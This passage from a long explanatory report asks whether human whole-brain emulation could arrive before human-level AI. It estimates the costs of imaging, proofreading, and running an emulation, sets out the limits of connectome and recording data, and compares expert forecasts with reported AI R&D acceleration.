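At $100 million for a whole mouse brain, each neuron would cost about $1.40. Starting from Wellcome's average, costs would take 33 to 40 years to fall to that level at the historical rate. Schons expects them to reach it in about five years.

### What would a human brain cost?

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Estimates of the cost of imaging a human brain range from about $4 billion to $100 billion or more, depending mainly on how fast the microscopes are.

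Scanning a human brain with 91-beam electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of an advanced electron microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, plus a similar amount for maintenance over three to five years. A microscope near the low end, with a price of $1.3 million and the same amount for five years of maintenance, would cost about $0.5 million a year, bringing the total for the scan to about $100 billion. At Wellcome's higher imaging costs, the total would be $480–720 billion.

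The $4 billion estimate assumes that light microscopes can image LICONN's expanded tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed, which is 56 times that of LICONN's microscope. At that speed, one microscope would need about 16,000 years to scan the brain. Finishing in one year would take about 16,000 ExA-SPIM microscopes, which cost up to $250,000 each, or up to $4 billion in total.

| Imaging method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Assumed cost per microscope-year | Total |
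|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscopes | 190,000 | $0.5 million | About $100 billion |
| LICONN at the speed of its 2025 test | 890,000 | $0.25 million | About $220 billion |
| LICONN's detail at ExA-SPIM's speed | 16,000 | $0.25 million | About $4 billion |

Without the 56-fold increase in speed, expansion microscopy would cost more than twice as much as electron microscopy. The low estimate therefore depends on a combination of speed and resolution that nobody has demonstrated. The estimate could also be too high, because microscopes that lasted five years instead of one would spread their purchase price over more scanning.

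Schons also estimates about $100 billion for a first human map, by multiplying his price for a first mouse map by 1,000 and assuming that microscopes and storage cost what they do now. He expects later human maps to cost tens of billions each. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests tens of billions for the entire first human emulation, which is less than his price for the map alone. Both figures can be right only if equipment becomes much cheaper before anyone builds an emulation.

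Proofreading may cost more than imaging. Proofreading a human brain at PATHFINDER's reported rate would take about 9 million person-years and cost roughly $180 billion, even at $10 an hour. All the lower estimates therefore depend on software that leaves people almost nothing to correct, which is a much stricter requirement for a human brain than for a mouse's.

The images would also fill about 15 percent of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Storing them would cost more than $2 trillion uncompressed, or about $19 billion with 128-fold compression, based on scaling up Payne's figure for a mouse. Moving the data is less of an obstacle. Scanning a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits per second before compression, and Google has reported networks inside its data centres that carry 13,000 terabits per second.

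## Is a wiring diagram enough to run a brain?

A wiring diagram is not enough to run a brain. Even a perfect map of a mouse or human brain would leave modellers guessing how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how both change with experience. Researchers disagree about how much of this they must measure, how much they could infer from anatomy, and whether they could do either without first understanding what the brain's circuits do.

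### What an electron microscope misses

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells and synapses in great detail but little of their chemistry, and much of a circuit's behaviour depends on chemistry.

Receptors are proteins that detect chemical signals on the receiving side of a synapse. Different receptors look alike in electron microscope images, yet they determine whether a given chemical excites or inhibits a neuron. In Shiu and colleagues' fly model, treating glutamate as excitatory stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding. Receptors also differ in how long their effects last. Some open a channel in the membrane at once, while others set off chemical reactions inside the cell that can change its responses, synapses or gene activity for hours.

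Ion channels determine how a neuron responds to its inputs. Two neurons with the same shape and synapses might have different ion channels, so that one fires steadily and the other in short bursts. They would look identical in a wiring diagram, but a downstream neuron that responds only to closely spaced spikes would react only to the bursting one.

Neuromodulators can switch a single neuron between these two ways of firing. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a philosophical critique of emulation, cites a review by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder. They report that neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse in the worm's connectome and can turn a whole circuit on or off. A single wiring diagram can therefore support several patterns of activity. Drugs that cause sleep or hallucinations similarly change people's behaviour quickly, probably without altering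 the wiring.

A model based on wiring alone could fail badly for the neurons that control the release of breast milk. While a baby suckles, these neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin. Researchers needed decades to reproduce these pulses in a model built from individual neurons. The version that Gareth Leng's group published in 2008 relies on chemicals released from dendrites, which normally receive signals, and on chemicals that spread through the tissue instead of crossing synapses. A modeller working only from a wiring diagram would have no reason to include either.

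Maps made with electron microscopes also miss many of the gap junctions that link neurons electrically. Current usually flows through these junctions in both directions, so two neurons may fire together even if the map shows no connection between them. The images do show glia, but not how they affect neurons. In larval zebrafish, for example, glia help the fish stop swimming when its efforts don't move it forward, so a simulated fish with only neurons might keep swimming.

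Newer methods can supply some of the missing chemistry. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) describes a larval zebrafish whose excitatory and inhibitory neurons carried fluorescent labels. The researchers photographed the labels before mapping the brain with an electron microscope. They identified the chemical type of more than 40,000 of some 180,000 cells, and classified most of 30 million synapses as excitatory, inhibitory or modulatory. The method removes one of the main guesses in the fly models, but it doesn't measure the strength of each synapse or identify its receptors.

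Dalrymple's plan would go further by identifying receptors with fluorescent labels in expanded tissue. According to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of the plan, it would most likely fail because researchers could not make enough distinguishable labels for the many proteins in a neuron's membrane. They might get around this by repeatedly washing out one set of labels and adding another, if the tissue could survive the washing.

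### Why recordings cannot fill the gap

If researchers could record every neuron in a living brain for long enough, they might work out how each one behaves without knowing its chemistry. No method can yet record every spike in a whole brain, even in small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, calcium imaging covers the most cells, about a million at a time in mouse cortex, but calcium levels change too slowly to show every spike. Voltage imaging, which films changes in the membrane's voltage, can detect single spikes but covers only tens of thousands of neurons.

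The gap between these methods and a whole human brain is enormous. Even if a microscope read a million neurons 20 times a second, it would take only 20 million readings a second. Catching individual spikes takes more like 200 readings per neuron per second. For a human brain, that is

86 billion neurons × 200 readings per second ≈ 17 trillion readings per second,

or about 860,000 times as many. A mouse brain would need 14 billion, or 700 times as many.

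Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data a recording can capture grew about 100-fold between 2008 and 2025. At that pace, it would be another 24 years before a recording could cover a mouse brain and 50 years before one could cover a human brain. Both projections assume that somebody finds a way to record deep inside the brain, where light from today's microscopes cannot reach.

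Even complete recordings would leave some of a model's settings uncertain. Suppose neurons A and B both send signals to neuron C, and A and B always fire together during the experiment. The recording then reveals only their combined effect. If that effect is 4 units, all three of these models fit the data perfectly:

| Strength of A's connection | Strength of B's connection | Input to C when both fire | Input to C when only A fires |
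|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 4 | 5 |

The models make different predictions when A fires without B. Researchers could find the right model by silencing B and watching C. If a wiring diagram showed that B has no connection to C, only the model in the first row would be possible.

### A zebrafish with both a recording and a map

The larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate in which researchers can currently record single neurons throughout the brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour recording of one six-day-old fish. The team held the fish's head still and projected moving patterns around it. Electrodes on its tail detected its attempts to swim, and the patterns moved in response. A microscope scanned the brain about once every 0.9 seconds, capturing the activity of 71,721 neurons but not their individual spikes. Afterwards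 the team imaged the same brain with an electron microscope.

Each of the 71,721 neurons could connect to any other, which gives about 5.1 billion possible connections. The recording contains about 565 million readings, or one for every nine possible connections. A map would rule out most of those connections. The labelled zebrafish had about 30 million synapses, so a brain like it has at most 30 million pairs of connected neurons. There would then be about 19 readings for each pair, although many would repeat the same information.

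ZAPBench, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, tests how well a model predicts the next half minute of this fish's brain activity from either the previous four seconds or the previous four minutes. Lueckmann's team compared each model with two simple guesses. One was that every neuron would stay at its recent average, and the other was that it would repeat its average past response to a pattern.

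Most models did better than the simple guesses, but not in every test. When models were given only four seconds of activity and had to predict half a minute ahead, 53 of 120 runs beat the guess based on earlier responses. Giving them four minutes of activity improved these longer predictions. The largest errors clustered in certain regions, including a part of the forebrain that probably helps with learning and memory.

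On ZAPBench, when models were given four minutes of activity, those that predicted each neuron from its own past did about as well as those that combined information from many neurons. A model can therefore score well without representing any connections between neurons. Since neurons do affect one another, Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the models combining information from many neurons were not using it well.

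*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports a later attempt to make up for the missing map, using a model that learned its own "functional connectome" from the recording. The model matched others based on each neuron's activity but did not beat the best model trained directly on video of the brain.

The real connectome is still unfinished. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a dataset that combines activity and wiring from one zebrafish, with about 140,000 neurons in the map. This is apparently the same fish, in which case the recording covers only about half of those neurons. Janelia expects proofreading to take about 35 person-years, or half an hour per neuron, which is similar to the figure for flies. Google Research still described the combined dataset as preliminary in September 2026. Outside laboratories can request a draft, but they must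 agree not to submit papers based on it before 1 December 2027. Nobody has yet reported whether the fish's own wiring improves predictions of its activity.

### Would the map improve predictions?

The most relevant evidence so far comes from a simulated zebrafish whose wiring is known exactly. The fish turns and swims to follow moving patterns, and this behaviour depends on a small circuit. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tried to predict the activity of 36 units in that circuit. They used a language model to write and improve hundreds of candidate programs, trained each one on three kinds of visual motion, and tested it on a fourth.

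The best program predicted activity almost perfectly for the kinds of motion it was trained on, but did badly on the new kind. It also inferred the wrong wiring. In the simulated fish, a group of units responds to signals from an earlier stage of visual processing. The program instead relied on connections between units within the group, which the simulated fish does not have.

The researchers then repeated the search, giving the language model the connections that existed but not their strengths or whether they excited or inhibited. The best program from this search inferred the missing signs and relative strengths. Its errors in estimating how units affect one another were less than a thirtieth of the earlier program's, and it predicted responses to the new kind of motion much better.

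This supports the idea that a wiring diagram and recordings can make up for each other's gaps, but the test was much easier than a real brain. The researchers could observe every unit they modelled, and they gave the program hints about how the circuit was organised. The data had no measurement noise, and nothing acted outside the known connections. In the worm, by contrast, signals often don't follow the wiring, so a model that relies on a map could be wrong.

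The simulation also showed that predicting brain activity depends heavily on knowing what the fish senses. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input, its activity faded and its predictions were worse than a simple average of past activity. In a real fish, unrecorded smells, sounds and touches could likewise make a correct model look wrong.

### Working out function from structure

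Nobody can record every neuron in a mammal's brain, so modellers will have to infer how most of them behave. One way would be to record some neurons, measure the shape and chemistry of those same cells, and train a model to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry. The model could then estimate how neurons behave in a brain nobody has recorded.

Suitable training data are only beginning to appear. Few datasets combine structure and activity from the same animal, and those that do, including MICrONS, lack most of the relevant chemistry. In February 2026 a team from Janelia and the Donders Institute introduced WARP, a method that measures both activity and gene expression in cells throughout a larval zebrafish's brain. Doing something similar in mammals would be much harder, because researchers can record only a small part of their brains at a time.

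In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, neuroscientist Ila Fiete says early attempts to infer neurons' functions from connectomes show some promise. These attempts use what researchers already know about the circuits. Fiete expects whole brains to be harder because researchers don't know what most of the brain's circuits do.

### How would an emulation learn?

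Most current whole-brain models have fixed synapses, so at best they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To build a model that could learn a job, researchers would also need to know the rules by which synapses change.

One simple family of rules has the form

Δw = η × a × b × m.

Here Δw is the change in a synapse's strength, a and b are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, m is the level of a neuromodulator such as dopamine, and η sets the speed of learning. If m is zero, the synapse stays the same however active the neurons are. A researcher who recorded only the neurons' activity might conclude that the synapse could not change.

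To work out such a rule, researchers need to know a synapse's strength before and after some known activity. A scan destroys the tissue, so it can measure each synapse only once. Scanning a second animal does not solve this, because that animal will have different synapses and a different history. Laboratories can measure the same synapses repeatedly in cultured cells or brain slices, but synapses may behave differently there than in a living animal.

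Rules that act over hours are especially easy to miss. An animal that eats something new and becomes ill a few hours later learns to avoid that taste, but not if the illness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) traced this to two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. A researcher who looked only at the previous few seconds of activity would be unable to explain the animal's response to illness.

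Connectomes can still help researchers study learning. According to Google Research, a 2026 study led by Columbia University combined a map of a circuit in the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. Google Research calls the resulting model the most complete one of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

According to a 2026 argument, slightly wrong learning rules in an emulation would alter the person much as long-term drug use can. The emulation might still think and speak coherently, but differ from the original person in learning, emotion and personality. Some antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair the formation of memories, and lack of sleep disrupts the storage of new memories. By contrast, some people can still think and speak after losing large amounts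 of brain tissue, which suggests that moment-to-moment processing is more robust.

The comparison is suggestive, but drugs are an imperfect test of learning rules. Benzodiazepines, for example, impair memory but also immediately strengthen inhibition, so their effects don't isolate errors in learning. A small error in an emulation's rules could also build up over years of simulated experience. Such errors matter most when copying a particular person. A generic emulation with slightly unusual emotions might still do useful work if it could learn reliably.

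### Must researchers understand a brain to copy it?

According to the roadmap, builders need not understand the whole brain. The main objection is that they must know what a circuit is for to decide which details to measure. If a model behaves incorrectly, the cause might be a missing receptor, a gap junction or a slow chemical process. Researchers can test each possibility if they know what the circuit should do, but otherwise they may not even notice that the model is wrong. The oxytocin researchers knew what they were trying to reproduce, and reproducing it still took them decades.

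The fly models give each side some support. Shiu and colleagues needed no theory of how the circuit works to make their predictions about feeding, but Lappalainen and colleagues could model motion detection only because they already knew what the circuit was for. Testing an emulation's overall behaviour could show that something was wrong even if no one understood each circuit, but not which detail was missing.

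Zanichelli and colleagues propose settling the matter with experiments on worms, larval zebrafish and flies. Researchers would collect data on activity, wiring and chemistry from the same animals to find out which details a faithful model needs. For example, they could remove gap junctions from a model and see whether it still predicts what happens when an experimenter silences a neuron. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, proposes a similar programme for the worm, combining its wiring diagram with the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

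This is the most direct way to replace opinion with evidence, although the results may not carry over to mammals, partly because most worm neurons do not fire spikes. The work would also need more people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Mandelbaum's objection is partly philosophical. Neuromodulators and hormones change people's moods and drives without changing their wiring, so a connectome alone cannot determine someone's psychology. Mandelbaum concludes that emulation's supporters must accept one of two possibilities. The mind may depend on details below the level of neurons, in which case builders will need much more data and understanding than supporters suggest. Or consciousness may depend on biological material itself, in which case no program can be conscious. Mandelbaum does not claim to know that this second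 theory is true, only that philosophers have not ruled it out.

Mandelbaum argues that emulations might be useless as AI if they were not conscious. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires and no reason to do anything. On some theories, it could not have beliefs either, and would be only a giant calculator that nobody knew how to control.

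The argument about chemistry is convincing against the claim that a connectome is enough, but the roadmap allowed for models that include chemistry, and needing some chemistry doesn't imply needing every molecule. The argument about motivation is weaker. An accurate emulation would reproduce the signals that make a person act, and those signals would have the same effects on its behaviour whether or not it felt anything. If an emulation did nothing, it would therefore be an inaccurate copy.

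### Starting from activity instead

Stanford's digital-twin project does not use a wiring diagram. It plans to collect brain scans for five years instead. According to The Transmitter, private donors, including the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, are paying for the project, but Stanford has not disclosed how much they are giving.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans ten rounds of experiments, each covering a different area of mental life. Participants will do similar tasks with two kinds of scanner, at separate times. A powerful MRI scanner will locate brain activity to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors worn on the head will time it to within about a millisecond. The team hypothesises that an AI model trained to match both scanners' data and the participants' behaviour will describe brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, rivalling recordings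 from inside the brain.

This would be a remarkable result, because the scanners average the activity of so many cells. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and many different patterns of activity among them could produce the same average. In the simulated zebrafish, a program given every unit's activity still inferred the wrong wiring. Stanford's team will have much coarser data from a far larger brain, and no connectome to narrow the possibilities.

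The model could still be useful without being an emulation. The team hopes it will help researchers understand brain disorders and test treatments, which may require accurate predictions only at the scale of brain regions. A good way to test the claim about finer detail would be to compare the model's predictions with recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. To show that the model also captures the causes of the recorded activity, the team would need to use it to predict what happens when a doctor stimulates part of the brain.

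## Could a human emulation arrive before machine learning reaches human level?

A human emulation is very unlikely to arrive before human-level machine learning. The most detailed recent forecast puts one in the late 2040s if the work goes well, and allows for another 20 to 50 years if it doesn't. Forecasts for human-level machine learning run from 2027 to about 2050, and the newest ones give dates near the start of that range. AI could speed up work on emulation, but an AI that could save decades of laboratory research would probably be close to human level itself.

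### When do researchers expect a human emulation?

Schons expects researchers to begin with brains of fewer than a million neurons, then emulate a mouse and finally a human. His dates come from trends in the technology and dozens of conversations with experts. He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and says costs could easily be ten times higher.

| Emulation | Expected date | Expected cost | With the delays and overruns he allows for |
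|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | No range given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 2040s, about $10 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2060s to late 2090s, hundreds of billions |

The later dates depend on success with a small brain, and the schedule is tight. If a validated fly or fish model took until 2034, researchers would have about five years in the 2030s to emulate a mouse. The NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. Both the mouse and human emulations would also depend on inferring function from structure, which Schons calls speculative. He adds that the dates could slip if modellers need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

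Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, since researchers will have to combine data from many brains. He also requires it to include plasticity, so his dates are for a model that could learn.

Other forecasts add little independent evidence. The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human. But one of its researchers, Anton Arkhipov, helped write the 2025 report that Schons led, so the two forecasts share a source. Sandberg's 2014 model has a midpoint of 2064, which falls within Schons's range.

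Another group of supporters was confident that emulation is possible but gave no date. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. On average, they gave a 62 percent chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. Fourteen of them expected it to be the first revival method available. These answers are optimistic, because reviving a particular person is harder than building a generic emulation. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose this field are probably more hopeful than other scientists.

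### What can machine learning do in December 2026?

Machine learning has made the most progress on tasks whose answers people or computers can check. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and computers have verified the proofs. AI has also begun to speed up its own development.

The best evidence of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

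Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining scores from many tests, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

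METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

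METR's tests of public models support the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Progress on less clearly defined work is more uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which summarizes the METR assessment, gives as the main caveat that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Many jobs consist largely of such tasks.

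### When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones in the automation of AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, which made the group's dates only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

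METR's assessment changed their view much more. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

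LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) run by the Forecasting Research Institute, predicts a much later date. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares LEAP's forecast with those of the AI Futures Project and the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast | When made |
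|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to code | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| AGI (LEAP) | AI outperforms top-10-percent experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a human costs | 2050 (median) | April–May 2026 |
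| AGI (*State of AI Report*) | None given | 2027 | October 2026 |

LEAP's definition comes closest to what forecasters of emulation would need "human-level AI" to mean. An AI that surpassed every human at AI research might still be worse than people at law or management, though it could probably help its developers close those gaps quickly. The *State of AI Report* usually grades its own predictions, but nobody can grade this one without a definition. Last year the report counted two of ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

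The LEAP median is the only one of these dates that overlaps with the emulation forecasts. It implies even odds that AI will still fall short in 2050, when Schons's first human emulation might already be running. But this compares a middle estimate for AI with an optimistic one for emulation. The panel also answered about six months before METR published its findings. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

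In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself, but he adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit an obstacle. Even so, forecasts of 2027 would have to be at least two decades too early for emulation to come first.

### Would more money change the order?

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and funding specifically for it is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Technology companies invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, about 10,000 times as much if emulation receives $30 million.

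Schons expects emulating a fly, a mouse and a human to cost tens of billions of dollars in total, a fraction of one year's spending on AI infrastructure. That much money could speed up work that teams can do in parallel. For example, laboratories could map and record many flies and fish at once instead of waiting years for one animal. The first project to combine activity and wiring from a single zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019, but Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper. The money could also pay for more microscopes. Manufacturers now sell only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds worldwide each year.

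Extra money would do less for problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as recording single neurons deep in a mammal's brain. Training people also takes time. Schons points out that much of the necessary skill is tacit, and that scientists acquire it over years or decades of hands-on work. Projects would still have to proceed roughly in order, since a team that scanned a human brain before testing its methods on a mouse might miss something essential.

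A large budget could plausibly bring Schons's dates forward by years. But few investors have a reason to spend that much while trained AI earns money sooner. A programme started in 2027 would also still be building its first small models when some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research.

### Which steps could AI speed up?

A more promising case for emulation is that AI itself will do much of the work. Tools such as PATHFINDER already reduce proofreading, but much of the remaining work is laboratory work.

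| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Recording living brains | Designing experiments and analysing data | Inventing and testing instruments, and waiting for animals to behave |
| Preserving and staining tissue | Robotic handling | Chemical reactions |
| Imaging | Designing and operating microscopes | Building enough microscopes and running them |
| Tracing and proofreading | Nearly everything | Running the software on a huge number of images |
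| Working out how neurons behave and learn | Building models and choosing measurements | Growing neurons and experimenting on them |
| Writing and running the emulation | Writing faster software | Making enough chips |
| Validation | Designing tests and comparing results | Training and observing real animals |

AI research shows how much a bottleneck can dilute faster thinking. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's overall pace. Better models come from more computing as well as better algorithms. If the growth in computing hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

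progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × experiments).

If the experiments stay the same, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find, which raises the boost needed for a doubling to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. On these assumptions, making researchers ten times faster only about doubles the pace of AI progress, even in a field where experiments run on computers.

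Emulation experiments involve animals and tissue, so the limit could be tighter. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply along a pipeline with dozens of steps that depend on one another. If AI makes tracing a thousand times faster but staining no faster, the project still has to wait for the staining. A simple way to express this is

T = T_lab + T_thinking / s,

where T is the total time, T_lab is the part that AI cannot shorten, T_thinking is the rest, and s is how many times faster AI makes it. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about 22 years away.

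| Share of the 22 years that AI cannot shorten | Time left if the rest goes ten times faster | Time left if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6 years | 4 years |
| 50 percent | 12 years | 11 years |
| 80 percent | 18 years | 18 years |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The formula is also too simple, because extra equipment can shorten some laboratory work and teams can work on several steps at once. Still, the large AI speed-up in the top row could bring emulation to the early 2030s, well before LEAP's date for AGI.

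That outcome would require AI to become extremely good at neuroscience and then stay below human level for years. An AI that could do nearly all the thinking in emulation research would have to choose experiments, interpret messy results and invent methods, so it could probably do most other intellectual work too. A tenfold boost at Anthropic, where researchers mostly write code, is also weak evidence that today's AI could do the same for people who stain tissue and record from mice.

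### How soon could emulation follow human-level AI?

Even if human-level AI arrives and improves until thinking no longer limits the research, a human emulation would still probably take at least six months, and more realistically a year or longer, because several of the physical steps have to happen one after another.

Researchers would first need to know how neurons and synapses change with experience. One approach is to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known way, preserve them after a set time and measure what changed. The neurons need one to three months to mature before each experiment can start. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take, but at $30 to $100 each, a million would cost up to $100 million and a hundred million up to $10 billion.

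AI might replace some of these experiments with simulations of individual molecules, but at present that is far more expensive. It has taken about 2,400 processor-hours to simulate ten seconds of one chemical signal in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite where a synapse forms. Learning involves many such signals acting over minutes or hours. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the computing time, and AI would be well suited to finding them, but researchers would still have to check the simulations against real neurons.

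The next step would be to scan a mouse, run the model and compare it with living mice. Each attempt would take at least two months on an optimistic schedule, and researchers would probably need several. Skipping this step would be reckless, because scanning destroys the brain and so can't be repeated.

Scanning the human brain would then be a large industrial operation. If technicians cut it into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each block would need about a day and a half of chemical reactions to embed, expand and stain it. Imaging each block would then take one microscope about five days, even with the combination of LICONN and ExA-SPIM, which has not yet been demonstrated. To finish in a year, laboratories would have to process about 3,300 blocks a day, using 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers or equivalent robots.

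A faster scan would need proportionally more equipment. A six-month programme might allow two months for growing and testing neurons, two for a single mouse and two for the human brain. The human scan would need 96,000 microscopes, which factories would have to build before anyone knew whether the earlier work would succeed. A year or more is therefore much more plausible than six months. Validating the result could take longer still, since changes in memory or personality may appear only after months of simulated life.

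These estimates would put emulation decades earlier than Schons's dates, but they assume that human-level AI arrives first. They are therefore a reason to expect emulation soon after AI, if people still want it, but not before.

### What would one emulation cost to run?

An emulation would compete with human workers and with trained AI, so its running cost matters as well as its date. Take a fairly detailed model with five compartments per neuron and 170 trillion synapses. If the computer updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, at eight operations per update, the synapses alone would require

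170 trillion × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Most of that work would be wasted, because a typical synapse receives only about one signal a second. A program could instead update each synapse only when a signal arrives. That takes about 100 operations per signal, or 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s for all the synapses. The neurons would then need more computing than the synapses, about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

With the arithmetic reduced this far, memory becomes the main constraint. To learn, the model must store each synapse's current strength and some record of its recent activity. This comes to about 3.5 petabytes, or 20 bytes per synapse. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need about 40,000 of them. Leaving out the weakest half of the synapses would reduce this to about 20,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the cost is

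20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour,

or about $350 million a year. The number of chips matches Schons's estimate for a model with much simpler neurons, which needs a similar amount of memory.

The emulation would think at roughly human speed. Each chip would handle about 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update them. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time. Running five times faster than real time would leave 20 microseconds per step, enough for the calculation and some communication. Running ten times faster would leave 10 microseconds, too little even for the calculation.

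A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. An emulation would cost 200 times as much per hour of work if it ran in real time, and 40 times as much if it ran at five times human speed. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large AI model, assuming 8 to 16 chips per copy.

Several assumptions could move these figures a long way.

| Assumption | Chips | Cost per hour |
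|---|---|---|
| The model needs only the strongest quarter of synapses | About 10,000 | About $20,000 |
| It needs the strongest half | About 20,000 | About $40,000 |
| It needs every synapse | About 40,000 | About $80,000 |
| Every synapse needs constant updating | 400,000 to 1 million | $0.8–2 million |

Nobody has tested how many synapses a detailed brain model can lose and still work. The last row would apply if slow chemical changes inside synapses affected behaviour and a program had to recalculate them frequently.

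Cheaper computers would matter even more by the time an emulation existed. If the cost of computing kept falling tenfold every 6.2 years, as it did between Roadrunner and Frontier, $40,000 of computing today would cost about $11 in 2048. That trend might not last, and memory might not get cheaper as quickly. Still, running costs alone don't rule out useful emulations in the late 2040s, though they make emulation much less competitive if it arrives in the next few years. Trained AI would also benefit from cheaper chips.

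Another way to reduce the computing power needed would be to train a neural network to imitate the emulation. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's performance is 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly what one H100 can do at the precision common in AI. But the network could be a simulation rather than an emulation. Training the network to imitate how a person develops over years might also require running the original emulation for years.

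### What would have to be true for emulation to come first?

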